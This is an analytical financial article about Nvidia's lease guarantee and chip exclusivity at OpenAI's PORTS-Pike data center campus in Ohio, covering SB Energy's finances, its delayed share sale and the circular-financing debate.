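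When the deal was first reported in July, the proposed guarantee was about $250 billion. Bill Birmingham of Rex Financial said the reports doubled the cost of insuring Nvidia's debt against default for five years, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2bn for the second quarter*. The annual cost rose from 0.40 to 0.82 percent of the amount insured. If bondholders recovered 40 percent of what they were owed after a default, the higher cost would imply roughly a 1.4 percent chance of default each year, which is still low.

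Birmingham also said the reports caused Nvidia's market value to fall by about $250 billion. Nvidia would have lost that much if it had paid the entire proposed guarantee and recovered nothing, a very unlikely outcome. Investors may instead have been reacting to what the proposal implied about OpenAI's finances and future demand for chips.

### The missing schedule and other undisclosed terms

The schedule of guaranteed minimum values matters most, because it determines whether SB Energy or Nvidia takes the first loss. If those values decline evenly, as assumed above, SB Energy bears the first 11 percent of any drop in rent after five years.

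If the minimum instead fell like the balance on a 20-year loan at 8 percent interest, it would be about $92 billion at that point rather than $79 billion. That is more than the $89 billion value of OpenAI's remaining rent, so Nvidia would owe almost $3 billion even if new tenants paid the same rent as OpenAI had. In the slump case, Nvidia's payment would rise from $49 billion to $62 billion.

The secret discount rate has a smaller effect. A higher rate makes future rent worth less today and so increases the shortfall. In the slump case, Nvidia would pay about $45 billion at a 6 percent rate and $53 billion at 10 percent.

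The contract also defines SB Energy's equity in a building and the annual return on it, but no published clause uses that return. A redacted clause might limit Nvidia's payment once SB Energy has earned a certain profit, or divide the proceeds if a new tenant pays more than expected. The exhibits to the July-quarter report do not include the agreement in which OpenAI promises to repay Nvidia, so it is unclear whether OpenAI has pledged any assets to back that promise.

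## Nvidia's exclusive right to supply the chips

In return for its guarantee, Nvidia gets a campus that will run almost entirely on Nvidia equipment. Its exclusive right clearly covers the first phase, probably covers the second, and appears to last as long as OpenAI's 20-year leases. Supplying one full set of chips for the first phase would bring Nvidia $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue, which exceeds the most it could owe under the guarantee. It is still unclear who will finance those chips.

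### What OpenAI can install

In the joint announcement, Nvidia called itself the exclusive provider of "AI compute infrastructure" at the campus. That covers the Nvidia DSX platform that OpenAI is to use, which includes graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculations), general-purpose processors, the networking that connects them and the software that runs the system.

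DSX is also a design for entire data centers. Nvidia (2026) described it in its August results as a "complete playbook" for designing, building and operating them. If SB Energy plans the cooling and wiring around Nvidia's racks, rival equipment might not fit without changes, even if the contract allows it. Futurum's *NVIDIA’s Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI’s Ohio Data Center* predicts that PORTS-Pike will become the flagship for the design, so Nvidia would have a site to show other developers.

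According to Nvidia's filings, the exclusivity has "limited exceptions". The 8-K does not list them, as State of AI points out, and neither does the July-quarter report. They might cover storage, ordinary servers or small test systems. Because the exceptions are described as limited, OpenAI probably could not fill a whole 472-megawatt building with another company's chips.

The exclusive right restricts what OpenAI may install but does not by itself oblige OpenAI to buy anything, so Nvidia would sell nothing for a building that OpenAI left empty. Nvidia has disclosed no price or minimum purchase for the Ohio site.

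### Whether it covers the second phase

Nvidia wrote in its July-quarter report that "the site will exclusively host NVIDIA AI infrastructure" in exchange for the guarantees. Kirkland & Ellis, SB Energy's law firm, says the credit support is limited to 4.25 IT-gigawatts but mentions no such limit on the exclusivity. A news report carried by the stock exchange operator Euronext also calls Nvidia the exclusive chip provider for a facility of up to 8 gigawatts. Some other reports, however, apply the exclusivity only to the first phase.

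Nvidia's sales forecast suggests otherwise. Nvidia puts OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 gigawatts of its equipment, rising to about 16 if Nvidia extends the arrangement to the second phase. If the second phase had to use Nvidia equipment regardless, the 12 gigawatts should already include it. Nvidia may have left it out only as a precaution, because buildings without a guarantor might never open. But Nvidia's exclusivity on those eight buildings may also depend on Nvidia guaranteeing them.

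The exclusivity probably applies to the whole campus, because the companies' direct statements are stronger evidence than a forecast. Its scope matters most if Nvidia declines to guarantee the second phase. OpenAI would then need another guarantor, and some of the most likely candidates make AI chips themselves. Google, for example, would have little reason to guarantee buildings where only Nvidia could supply the chips.

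### How long it lasts

Nvidia wrote that the campus will host its equipment "under 20-year leases to OpenAI." The right therefore probably expires separately for each building, in about 2048 for the first and 2050 for the last in the first phase.

It is unclear from Nvidia's public descriptions of the deal whether the exclusivity would continue if the guarantee ended early, as it would if OpenAI achieved a satisfactory credit rating. If the exclusivity continued, Nvidia would keep its reward without bearing the risk any longer. If it ended too, OpenAI could install its own chips in Ohio, which would give it another reason to seek a good rating.

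It is also somewhat unclear who has to comply with the exclusivity. Constellation Research's *OpenAI, Nvidia, SB Energy finalize Ohio AI infrastructure deal* presents it as a restriction on OpenAI, while Nvidia's wording applies it to the site. If it applies to the site, a company that took over a building from OpenAI would also have to use Nvidia equipment.

### Revenue from each generation

Nvidia estimates that each generation of its systems at PORTS-Pike could include about 1.5 million GPUs and bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. That is $100,000 to $133,000 per GPU, including a share of the other processors, networking and software. Nvidia gives the estimate directly after describing the first phase but does not state which capacity it covers. Two other figures help to settle the question:

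| Estimate | Amount | Capacity | Amount per IT-GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's range, if it covers the first phase | $150–200 billion | 4.25 IT-GW | $35–47 billion |
| Nvidia's range, if it covers the whole campus | $150–200 billion | 8.02 IT-GW | $19–25 billion |
| Nvidia equipment for OpenAI through 2030 | $600 billion | About 16 GW | $38 billion |
| Chip financing reported in July | Up to $350 billion | About 8 IT-GW | $44 billion |

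Both of the other figures fit the first phase and are far too high for the whole campus. (If the $600 billion is for 12 gigawatts, it comes to $50 billion per gigawatt, which is even further from the whole-campus figure.)

The power supply also indicates that the 1.5 million GPUs correspond to 4.25 gigawatts rather than the whole campus. Dividing 4.25 gigawatts among them leaves 2.8 kilowatts for each. A rack of Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, holds 72 GPUs and draws roughly 200 kilowatts, which is also about 2.8 kilowatts per GPU. If the GPUs were spread over the whole campus, each would have 5.3 kilowatts, almost twice what it needs.

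Nvidia's estimate therefore almost certainly covers the first phase. At the same price per gigawatt, the second phase would add $133 billion to $178 billion, and filling the whole campus once would cost OpenAI $283 billion to $378 billion. These numbers are rough, because the buildings will start opening in 2028 and will probably hold systems that Nvidia has not yet priced.

### Compared with the guarantee

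Supplying one generation of equipment for the first phase would bring Nvidia revenue of 1.4 to 1.9 times the guarantee's $105 billion cap. For each gigawatt of IT capacity, Nvidia would receive $35 billion to $47 billion in revenue and pay at most $24.7 billion under the guarantee.

Profit is a better comparison than revenue, since Nvidia has to pay to make the chips. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 74.8 percent in the October quarter, according to Nvidia. At that margin, the first generation of chips would earn it $112 billion to $150 billion before research and other overheads. If OpenAI later defaulted and Nvidia had to pay the full cap, Nvidia could still come out slightly ahead, provided it had already been paid for the chips.

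But this overstates what Nvidia gains from the guarantee, because it might have sold many of the same chips anyway. Nvidia reported supply constraints in August, and when chips are scarce, other customers will buy any GPUs that do not go to Ohio. The guarantee earns Nvidia extra money only if there would otherwise be too few powered buildings to hold its chips, or if OpenAI would otherwise have filled the site with a rival's chips.

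Nvidia clearly worries about the first case, since it warned in the same filing that shortages of land, power, building shells and capital could delay customers' purchases. It has $279 billion of supply commitments, of which $267 billion falls due by January 2029, so it needs its customers to have somewhere to put the finished systems. The Ohio campus would help only toward the end of that period.

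The campus is a large source of sales even for Nvidia. If sales of the first generation of chips were spread evenly over 2028 to 2030, they would add $50 billion to $67 billion a year, equal to 11 to 14 percent of Nvidia's annualized revenue in the October quarter.

### Replacing the chips over 20 years

If OpenAI replaced all the chips every five years, the first phase would use four generations over the 20-year leases and bring Nvidia $600 billion to $800 billion at today's estimate. Replacing them every ten years would mean two generations and half as much revenue for Nvidia.

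Working computers may be worth replacing because the building's power supply is fixed. Once the equipment in a 472-megawatt building draws 472 megawatts, OpenAI can't add more, even if there is floor space left. It can then get more computing out of the building only by replacing old chips with newer ones that do more work per watt.

Suppose the existing equipment in one IT-gigawatt earns $4 billion a year after electricity costs. A new generation that does three times the work with the same power would earn $12 billion, so upgrading would add $8 billion a year. New equipment in the middle of Nvidia's price range costs $41 billion, or $8.2 billion a year over five years before interest, so OpenAI would do slightly better to keep the existing equipment. If the new generation did four times the work, upgrading would add $12 billion a year and clearly be worthwhile. The rent does not affect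 the choice, because OpenAI owes it either way.

These earnings are invented, but they show why owners would not automatically upgrade. Huang's remark that older Nvidia chips were rising in price supports his argument that the equipment keeps its value, but it weakens his argument for repeated upgrades. Owners have less reason to replace machines that can still earn good money.

Several other things could stop or delay an upgrade:

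- OpenAI might not be able to raise the money for each new generation.
- Lenders might still have a claim on the old chips, and OpenAI would have to repay them before selling the machines.
- The buildings might need a refit first.
- Late in a lease, OpenAI would have few years left in which to use the new equipment at the site.

A customer at the Ohio campus can't switch to a rival's chips, but it can keep using the Nvidia chips it already has. This limits what Nvidia can charge for new ones, and Nvidia could cut its prices if too few customers upgraded.

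### Who would buy and own the chips

SB Energy will not own the chips. OpenAI could buy them itself, or a financing company could buy them and rent them to OpenAI. The companies have not announced which they will choose.

Nvidia sells some systems directly and others through manufacturers that assemble the servers. Its quarterly report lists AI model makers among its direct customers, so OpenAI could buy either way. Payment is generally due soon after delivery. Nvidia sometimes gives customers 90 days to a year to pay for large data centers, but describes this as an option for investment-grade customers. OpenAI has no credit rating, so it would probably need the money by the time the chips arrived.

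If OpenAI bought the chips outright, it would keep any value they had left at the end, but it would also bear the loss if they became obsolete early. A financing company would take on some of that risk and charge for it. If it lent $175 billion for the first phase at 8 percent interest, repaid in equal annual payments over five years, OpenAI would pay about $44 billion a year, more than four times its estimated first-phase rent. Over the five years, interest would add $44 billion to the purchase price.

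If OpenAI rented the chips for a shorter term than the building lease, it could return them after four or five years and rent newer ones. But it would then depend on investors being willing to finance the next generation, possibly at a much higher interest rate.

### The $350 billion talks and the $500 billion plan

On July 27, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reported $350 billion of chip financing, which would have been enough to buy the chips for most or all of the campus at Nvidia's prices. Together with the guarantee then under discussion, Nvidia would have backed as much as $600 billion of spending on one customer at one site.

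Two weeks later, Nvidia announced a plan that relies on other companies' money to fund AI infrastructure. It signed preliminary memorandums of understanding with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. Together they aim to raise more than $500 billion over time.

Nvidia describes the plan for the six firms' money as one for its customers and partners generally, so the money is not reserved for OpenAI. Nvidia's August filings do not connect the plan to PORTS-Pike. Filling the first phase alone would take 30 to 40 percent of $500 billion. Nvidia warned in its quarterly report that the memorandums "may not lead to definitive agreements," and it is unclear whether any has since become a binding contract.

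Analysts disagreed about how much the plan reduces Nvidia's risk. State of AI reports that Vivek Arya of Bank of America saw a shift away from Nvidia financing its own customers, while traders at Wells Fargo thought Nvidia would still be part of the financing. Nvidia's shares fell 2.9 percent on the day of the announcement.

The quarterly report, published two weeks later, supports both views. The six firms would provide the money and decide for themselves which projects to finance. But Nvidia may choose to offer "limited residual-value support" for part of a project, which means it would cover some of the loss if the chips turned out to be worth less than expected.

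Such support would add to Nvidia's risk in Ohio, because one OpenAI default could lead to claims against Nvidia for both the buildings and the chips. If Nvidia covered a fifth of a $175 billion chip purchase, for example, its maximum exposure to the first phase would rise from $105 billion to $140 billion. A guarantee on chips is also riskier per dollar than one on buildings, because a new tenant may lease an empty building a few years later, but by then its chips would be out of date.

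### What OpenAI gives up

OpenAI has been trying to depend less on Nvidia. In October 2025, AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, announced that OpenAI would install 6 gigawatts of AMD chips. A week later, OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom announced plans for 10 gigawatts of chips that OpenAI designs itself, all due to be installed by the end of 2029. OpenAI's chip is reportedly named Jalapeño. In January 2026, OpenAI agreed to use 750 megawatts of computing from Cerebras, a company that makes unusually large AI chips.

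As announced, these amounts total nearly 17 gigawatts, compared with about 12 gigawatts of existing and planned Nvidia equipment. Later agreements may have changed the amounts.

OpenAI can still carry out these agreements under the exclusivity, but it would need other sites for the other chips, with about twice the capacity of PORTS-Pike. Finding them could be difficult if land and power are as scarce as Nvidia argues. OpenAI also has a financial reason to find room for AMD's chips. AMD gave it warrants for up to 160 million AMD shares, which OpenAI earns partly by installing those chips.

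The larger cost may be the loss of bargaining power. If a rival's equipment could do the same work for 20 percent less, using it in the first phase would save OpenAI $30 billion to $40 billion on one generation of equipment. But the guarantee makes it cheaper for SB Energy to borrow. If it lowered the interest rate on $67 billion of construction debt from 10 to 7 percent, SB Energy would save about $31 billion over 20 years and might pass some of that on to OpenAI through lower rent.

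In this example, one generation of cheaper chips would be worth about as much to OpenAI as 20 years of cheaper loans to SB Energy. If OpenAI refilled the first phase with new chips four times, a difference of only 4 to 5 percent in chip prices would cancel out the savings on interest.

OpenAI might accept the exclusivity anyway for two good reasons. SB Energy depends on the guarantee to finance the campus, so OpenAI may not have been able to get the site without agreeing to use only Nvidia's chips. A rival's chips may also cost OpenAI more than their purchase price, because it would have to adapt its software to them and might not get enough of them in time.

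OpenAI keeps some leverage as well. If Nvidia charged too much for an upgrade in Ohio, OpenAI could keep running the old machines there and spend the money on AMD's chips or its own chips at another site. That threat will be more credible if Jalapeño works well and OpenAI has spare capacity elsewhere.

The restriction will probably do OpenAI little harm in 2028, when it will have had only a few years to test alternatives and will want all the Nvidia systems it can get. It could do much more harm from about 2033, when the first machines come due for replacement. By then, OpenAI's own chips may be cheaper to run than Nvidia's, but OpenAI would still have about 15 years left on the leases.

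## SB Energy's finances and who owns shares in it

SB Energy plans to spend about $176 billion over roughly six years, but at the end of September 2026 it had only about $1 billion in cash it could use freely. It has to borrow most of the money against OpenAI's future rent and raise much of the rest by selling shares. The leases and Nvidia's guarantee should make lenders willing to finance finished buildings, but they protect lenders much less during construction. SB Energy has also postponed its share sale from September to December or later.

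### What SB Energy has built

SB Energy has 2.2 gigawatts of solar farms and batteries, including a 900-megawatt solar farm in Texas that supplies a Google data center, according to SiliconANGLE. Projects under construction or contract bring the total to 5.5 gigawatts, according to Quartr.

Solar farms are simpler to build than data centers. A solar farm repeats the same few parts over a large area, and one section can start earning money while crews install the next. In a data center, the cooling, wiring and backup systems all have to work together before a tenant will accept the building.

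SB Energy had no data center in operation in June 2026, and Renaissance Capital lists only 223 employees, so contractors will have to do most of the work in Ohio. Latitude Media (2026) quotes the company's warning to investors that there is "no assurance that these projects or any other project will be completed." Most prospectuses include a similar warning, but few companies that issue one have so little experience in their main business. Axios (2026) calls SB Energy's bet on solving OpenAI's power shortage "a precarious perch."

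The two Texas campuses will provide the first evidence of whether SB Energy can build data centers. The company expects its first data center rent in late 2026. The larger campus, in Milam County, will be the better test because a single building at PORTS-Pike would be more than nine times as large as Cosmos, the smaller campus.

### Revenue and losses

Almost all of SB Energy's revenue still comes from selling electricity.

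| Period | Revenue | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $232.2 million | $106.1 million profit |
| 2025 | $213.5 million | $738 million loss |
| First half of 2026 | $138.7 million | $3.2 billion loss |
| First nine months of 2026 | $177.1 million | $1.9 billion loss |

The $3.2 billion figure comes from SentiSense's *SB Energy files for IPO backed by Nvidia's $3 billion investment*, and the nine-month figures come from Quartr's summary of the amended prospectus of November 19.

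First-half revenue was 66.4 percent higher than a year earlier, according to BNN Bloomberg's *SoftBank-backed SB Energy files for U.S. IPO as AI turbocharges infrastructure demand* (2026). Revenue for the first nine months was only 8 percent higher. Subtracting first-half revenue from the nine-month total leaves $38 million for the third quarter, less than half of the $81 million for the same quarter of 2025. The drop is odd for a solar company, whose farms produce a lot of power in summer. SB Energy may have changed how it classifies some income or marked down the value of its power contracts.

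Most of the loss comes from the warrants that SB Energy gave OpenAI for leasing the Milam County campus. Suppose a company gives a tenant a warrant to buy one share for $10 when the share is worth $50. The tenant could make $40 by using it, so the warrant is worth at least $40, which the company records as a liability. If the share rises to $70, the warrant is worth at least $60, and the company records a $20 loss without paying any cash. If the share then falls to $40, the company records a $30 gain.

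Revaluing warrants accounted for $1.2 billion, or 63 percent, of SB Energy's loss in the first nine months of 2026. Paying employees in shares accounted for another $594 million. Without these and other noncash items, the loss would have been $117 million. SB Energy's existing business therefore loses money, but little compared with what the company plans to spend on construction.

SB Energy's loss for nine months is smaller than its loss for the first six, so either it made a profit in the third quarter or the two figures measure different things, or both may be true. The warrants gained $1.9 billion in value between January and June but only $1.2 billion over the full nine months, so their value probably fell by about $700 million in the third quarter. A fall in the warrants' value counts as a gain, which would explain a little over half of the $1.3 billion difference between the losses.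 The nine-month figure is the loss attributable to SB Energy's own shareholders, while the half-year figure may also include outside investors' share of losses at its subsidiaries.

### Cash, debt and planned spending

On September 30, SB Energy had $997 million in unrestricted cash and $1.16 billion in restricted cash, which it can use only for particular purposes, such as a project that a lender is financing. It owed $4.6 billion, including $1.2 billion due within a year.

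The planned $176 billion averages about $2.4 billion a month. At that rate, the unrestricted cash would last 12 days. Actual spending will start much lower, because construction in Ohio has hardly begun, but SB Energy can't carry out much of the plan without new funding.

The debt due within a year is a more immediate problem because it exceeds SB Energy's unrestricted cash. The company plans to repay about $473 million of existing loans (the Hickory Facilities) with the first borrowing from a new credit facility. That would give it more time but wouldn't reduce its total debt. The company told investors that if the share sale raises less than expected, it will put committed projects and operating needs first.

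SB Energy can probably keep operating through 2027. Its underlying losses are small, and its majority owner, SoftBank, has strong reasons to support it, since SB Energy is building data centers for SoftBank and for OpenAI, one of SoftBank's largest investments. But borrowing has become expensive for SoftBank. In September it announced a sale of about $11.1 billion in foreign-currency bonds, including dollar bonds that pay 9.75 percent interest, according to 金融界's *手握4300亿美元远期合同仍难打动投资者！软银旗下SB Energy考虑推迟IPO，600亿美元估值遇冷* (2026), a Chinese account of the delayed share sale. Most of that money is for SoftBank's investment in OpenAI. If OpenAI got into trouble, SB Energy could need help at the same time as SoftBank became less able to provide it.

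### Project finance

With project finance, the company that owns a PORTS-Pike building would borrow the money, pledge the building and its lease as security, and repay its lenders from that building's rent. OpenAI's rent would typically go into an account the lenders control. It would cover running costs first, then interest and loan repayments, then any reserves the lenders require. SB Energy would get what remained.

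The lenders would usually have no claim on SB Energy's other property, so they care more about the lease than about the company's small revenue.

SB Energy has already borrowed this way on a smaller scale. In May 2026, a subsidiary sold $999 million of secured notes to finance Cosmos, according to Milbank. SoftBank's rent there averages about $167 million a year. At an illustrative interest rate of 10 percent, repaying the notes in equal annual payments over the 15-year lease would cost $131 million a year, less than the rent.

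A PORTS-Pike building would cost about $9.3 billion at SB Energy's average budget. If the company borrowed 80 percent, or $7.4 billion, and repaid it over 20 years, the project's financial viability would depend on the interest rate. The table uses the estimated average rent of $1.15 billion a year.

| Interest rate | Loan payments per year | Rent left over |
|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | $0.70 billion | $0.45 billion |
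| 9.75 percent | $0.86 billion | $0.29 billion |
| 15.76 percent | $1.24 billion | –$0.09 billion |

The middle rate is what SoftBank pays on its new dollar bonds. The highest, reported by 金融界, is the October yield on a bond from CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing. Lenders would probably charge less for a loan secured by a building, but at a high enough rate, loan payments could use up all the rent. Even the middle rate could be too high. If the rent starts at about $0.9 billion and rises over time, it would barely cover the first year's loan payments, and lenders usually want a comfortable margin.

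### How far the leases and the guarantee protect lenders

Once a building is open, its lenders can count on OpenAI's rent, backed by Nvidia's guarantee. But both start only at commencement, so neither helps to finish a building. If SB Energy borrowed $5 billion for a building and ran out of money when it was two-thirds complete, the lenders would have an unfinished building, no rent and, unless the undisclosed terms provide otherwise, no payment from Nvidia.

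Lenders can limit this risk by paying out the loan in stages as engineers confirm the work, or by requiring SB Energy to spend its own money first. On many projects, an outside contractor also agrees to a fixed price and pays for delays. SB Energy designs and builds its data centers through its own subsidiaries, so it would bear more of the cost of overruns and delays itself unless it passed that cost on to subcontractors. The lenders may also ask SoftBank to promise to cover overruns, which would make SoftBank's finances important to them too.

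SB Energy must also provide the part of the cost that lenders don't. If that part is 20 percent, it comes to about $17 billion for the first phase and $35 billion for all the data centers SB Energy has under contract. The planned share sale would raise $5 billion to $7 billion, and Nvidia has committed $3 billion. Together, these sums would cover roughly half of the $17 billion, or about a quarter of the $35 billion. SB Energy could raise more later by selling stakes in finished buildings or borrowing against their rising rent, but only if the first buildings open successfully.

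### SoftBank, OpenAI and Ares

In January 2026, SoftBank and OpenAI each agreed to invest $500 million in SB Energy, and the investment firm Ares provided another $800 million in redeemable preferred equity, according to OpenAI (2026). Ares's investment works partly like a loan, because owners of preferred shares generally get paid before ordinary shareholders, and SB Energy can or must buy redeemable shares back.

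OpenAI's warrants in SB Energy were worth $5.5 billion at the end of June, 11 times the cash it agreed to invest. That would be about 11 percent of SB Energy's value if the company were valued at $50 billion. The warrants are separate from the Ohio leases, but their value depends on Ohio, which accounts for most of SB Energy's expected revenue.

OpenAI holds about 4 million SB Energy warrants, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion* (2026). It will earn the right to use 1.73 million of them when SB Energy goes public, and the rest as the company's market value reaches certain levels. The 1.73 million would be worth about $2.4 billion at the average value of nearly $1,400 each. OpenAI therefore has a financial interest in SB Energy going public and in its having a high valuation afterward.

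### Nvidia's $3 billion investment

Nvidia's investment has two equal parts. It has prepaid $1.5 billion for shares that it will receive at 90 percent of the future offering price, under what lawyers call a prepaid forward contract. It has also agreed to buy another $1.5 billion of shares at the full offering price when SB Energy goes public. Suppose SB Energy sells its shares for $50 each:

| | Prepaid purchase | Purchase at the offering |
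|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's price per share | $45 | $50 |
| Shares for $1.5 billion | 33.3 million | 30 million |
| Value at the offering price | $1.67 billion | $1.5 billion |

Nvidia would gain $167 million on the prepaid shares on the first day if the price held. If SB Energy instead sold its shares for $25 each, Nvidia would get twice as many and still gain $167 million. The contract therefore protects Nvidia against a low offering price but not against a fall afterward. Other shareholders would bear the cost of a low price, because Nvidia would own more of the company: about 5 percent at a valuation of $60 billion and nearly 11 percent at $30 billion.

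The discount also compensates Nvidia for waiting. A gain of 11 percent over the nine months from August 2026 to May 2027 would equal interest of about 15 percent a year, well above what SoftBank pays on its bonds.

The prepayment gives SB Energy cash before the share sale. If Nvidia paid when it signed the contract on August 17, the payment was larger than all the unrestricted cash SB Energy held six weeks later. Without the prepayment, the company might have had to borrow more from SoftBank or a bank.

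卜's *全球最大数据中心融资遇阻！ 软银旗下SB Energy IPO延期，500亿美元估值遭质疑*, a Chinese account of a New York Times report, says that Nvidia cut its investment from $3 billion to $1.5 billion. The amended prospectus still lists both parts of the investment in November, so the $1.5 billion figure probably counts only one of them.

Nvidia will receive Class N shares, which carry no votes, so the investment won't weaken SoftBank's control. Nvidia's arrangement with SB Energy ends on May 15, 2027. If the share sale has not happened by then, the companies will probably have to extend or renegotiate the arrangement.

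### The postponed share sale

In May 2026, SoftBank hired banks for a public offering of SB Energy that could take place as early as September at a valuation above $50 billion, according to Newswav's *SoftBank hires banks for US IPOs of SB Energy and AI robotics*. SB Energy submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus on May 22, according to Renaissance Capital's *SoftBank-backed power infrastructure developer SB Energy files for an estimated $5 billion* (2026). When it published the prospectus on September 1, the company had applied to list on Nasdaq but had not set a price or a number of shares, according to SB Energy.

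The banks then struggled to find enough buyers at the price SB Energy wanted. The company held a call for investors with OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, and its head of infrastructure, Sachin Katti, but some investors took the call as a sign that SB Energy was worried, 卜 writes. The sale moved to mid or late October. On September 23, Bloomberg reported that SB Energy would start marketing the shares as soon as the Securities and Exchange Commission finished reviewing the prospectus, according to 황 (2026), in *[미국 특징주] SB에너지, IPO 착수...SEC 심사 마무리되면 로드쇼*, a Korean account.

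A month later, the company was considering waiting until December or 2027 to go public, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*. By then the banks valued SB Energy at about $60 billion, more than 200 times its annual revenue. Investors objected that this valuation was based entirely on income from buildings that were not yet operating. According to 金融界, Reuters Breakingviews calculated that only about a tenth of the data center revenue would arrive within six years.

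A rough estimate supports the investors. Suppose SB Energy borrows 80 percent of its $173 billion data center budget at 7 percent interest, pays the rest itself over four years and opens every building at the start of 2031. After loan payments, it would have about $8.4 billion of rent left each year for 20 years. To an investor who wants a return of 10 percent a year, the leases would be worth about $22 billion in late 2026, after subtracting SB Energy's own investment. If the buildings were still worth their full construction cost when the leases ended, that would add about $18 billion.

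That comes to about $40 billion before taxes and operating costs. To be worth $60 billion, SB Energy would need cheaper loans, profitable new contracts or investors willing to accept a lower return. The solar business adds some value, but its revenue is too small to make up the difference.

The market was also getting worse. On October 22, an index of chip stocks fell 6.7 percent, to more than 26 percent below its June high. Firmus, an Australian AI cloud company, had withdrawn its own share sale earlier that month. The nuclear company Holtec had paused its sale in September, mainly blaming uncertainty about data center development.

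SB Energy's executives were waiting to see how investors received Anthropic's share sale in November. On December 4, Anthropic's shares were about 45 percent above the offering price, according to Forlini. But that may not reassure SB Energy's investors much, because the company depends on OpenAI, whose revenue growth had stalled.

SB Energy was still private in early December, but its November 19 amendment shows that it had not given up on selling shares. With accounts through September, it can generally sell them until about mid-February 2027. After that, it will have to publish full-year accounts first, which would leave about three months before Nvidia's end date in May.

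## Whether the deal is circular financing

The deal is circular in that Nvidia is using its credit to help OpenAI lease buildings that will house Nvidia's chips. But Nvidia isn't paying for those chips. The debt its guarantee supports will pay for land, power and buildings, and OpenAI has to find the money for chips elsewhere. The main risk is that OpenAI's customers never pay enough to cover its costs. Nvidia could then lose sales and owe money on the guarantee at the same time.

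### Three ways to finance a customer

In circular financing, a supplier's money or credit helps pay for purchases of its own products. Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a $100,000 oven to a bakery that can't afford it. It could help in three ways:

- Cash: the manufacturer buys $100,000 of shares in the bakery, which spends the money on the oven. If the bakery fails, the shares are worthless.
- A loan: the manufacturer lends the bakery $100,000. If the bakery fails, the manufacturer loses whatever it can't recover by reselling the oven.
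- Credit: the manufacturer promises to cover the landlord's losses if the bakery stops paying rent. The bakery gets a shop it could not otherwise lease, but it still has to find $100,000 for the oven.

The manufacturer reports a $100,000 sale in every case, but the sale is weak evidence of demand for the bread if the manufacturer supplied the cash or the loan. It is better evidence if the manufacturer supplied only a guarantee, because someone else was willing to pay for the oven.

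### Where the money goes

At PORTS-Pike, Nvidia is mainly lending its credit, but it has also put cash into both OpenAI and SB Energy.

| Date | Flow | Amount | Does it return to Nvidia as chip sales? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | OpenAI and SoftBank agree to invest in SB Energy | $1 billion | No |
| February 2026 | Nvidia and SoftBank agree to invest in OpenAI | $30 billion each | Partly |
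| August 2026 | Nvidia makes its initial investment in SB Energy | $1.5 billion | No |
| During construction | Lenders finance the first phase, relying on Nvidia's guarantee | About $67 billion | No |
| From 2028 | OpenAI pays rent to SB Energy | $10.4 billion a year for the first phase | No |
| From 2028 | OpenAI, or a company that finances it, buys chips | $150–200 billion for the first phase | Yes |
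| After a default | Nvidia pays SB Energy any shortfall | Up to $105 billion | No |

The loan figure assumes that SB Energy borrows 80 percent of its construction budget. SB Energy does not buy the chips, so most of the money it receives goes to contractors and equipment makers.

OpenAI announced the two $30 billion investments after the earlier plan for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion stalled. OpenAI expects to burn $85 billion in 2026 and 2027, so it will probably have spent Nvidia's money before the first Ohio building opens. Much of that spending is on computing, so some of Nvidia's money probably returns to it through sales of chips for other sites.

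Nvidia spent a total of $42.4 billion on shares in other companies in the six months to July 26, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. If those companies had spent all of that money on Nvidia's chips, it would have made up 24 percent of Nvidia's revenue. The true share is probably much lower, because companies also spend investors' money on staff, buildings and other suppliers.

### The critics' argument

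The critics' argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Without Nvidia's credit, SB Energy could not finance the campus.
2. Without the campus, Nvidia could not sell chips there.
3. Part of the demand for Nvidia's chips therefore depends on Nvidia itself.

The first premise is well supported, since SB Energy told investors that its financing depends largely on the guarantee. The guarantee ends once OpenAI's own credit rating is good enough, so State of AI concludes that Nvidia's credit substitutes for the rating OpenAI lacks. Another company might have provided the guarantee instead, but few could support a project this large.

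The second premise is true of Ohio, but little follows from it about Nvidia's total sales while chips are scarce, because other customers would buy the same chips. If chips became plentiful, the guarantee would create sales that Nvidia would otherwise lose, and the critics' conclusion would matter much more.

The Ohio guarantee also can't have inflated Nvidia's 2026 revenue, because the campus has no buildings to put chips in. In August, Nvidia forecast that revenue would grow 70 percent in the fiscal year ending in January 2028. Analysts had expected about 44 percent. *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026) presents the forecast as an answer to critics of circular financing. But that fiscal year ends before the first Ohio lease is due to begin, so reaching the target would not show whether demand for the campus is real.

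### Huang's reply

Jensen Huang wrote on X, "Is this circular financing? No. OpenAI will pay the lease," according to Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee*.

Huang is right that OpenAI owes the rent, but the critics' argument doesn't depend on Nvidia paying it. Their first premise is that Nvidia's credit persuades lenders to finance the buildings, and State of AI raises the same objection. Huang largely accepted this premise in his longer post, where he wrote that AI developers are growing too fast to secure such sites on their own credit.

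The reply also leaves open where OpenAI will get the money. OpenAI spends far more than it earns and covers the difference with cash from investors, including Nvidia. Investors will in effect pay part of the rent until customers' payments cover OpenAI's costs.

### Scarce sites and real customers

A better defense is that Nvidia is securing a scarce resource its business needs, as it already does with memory and manufacturing capacity. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion in July to $390 billion in October, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). If a shortage of powered buildings would stop customers from using its chips, supporting a new site is a reasonable business decision.

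The comparison is imperfect because Nvidia can use memory in chips for any customer, while the Ohio guarantee ties it to one customer for up to 20 years.

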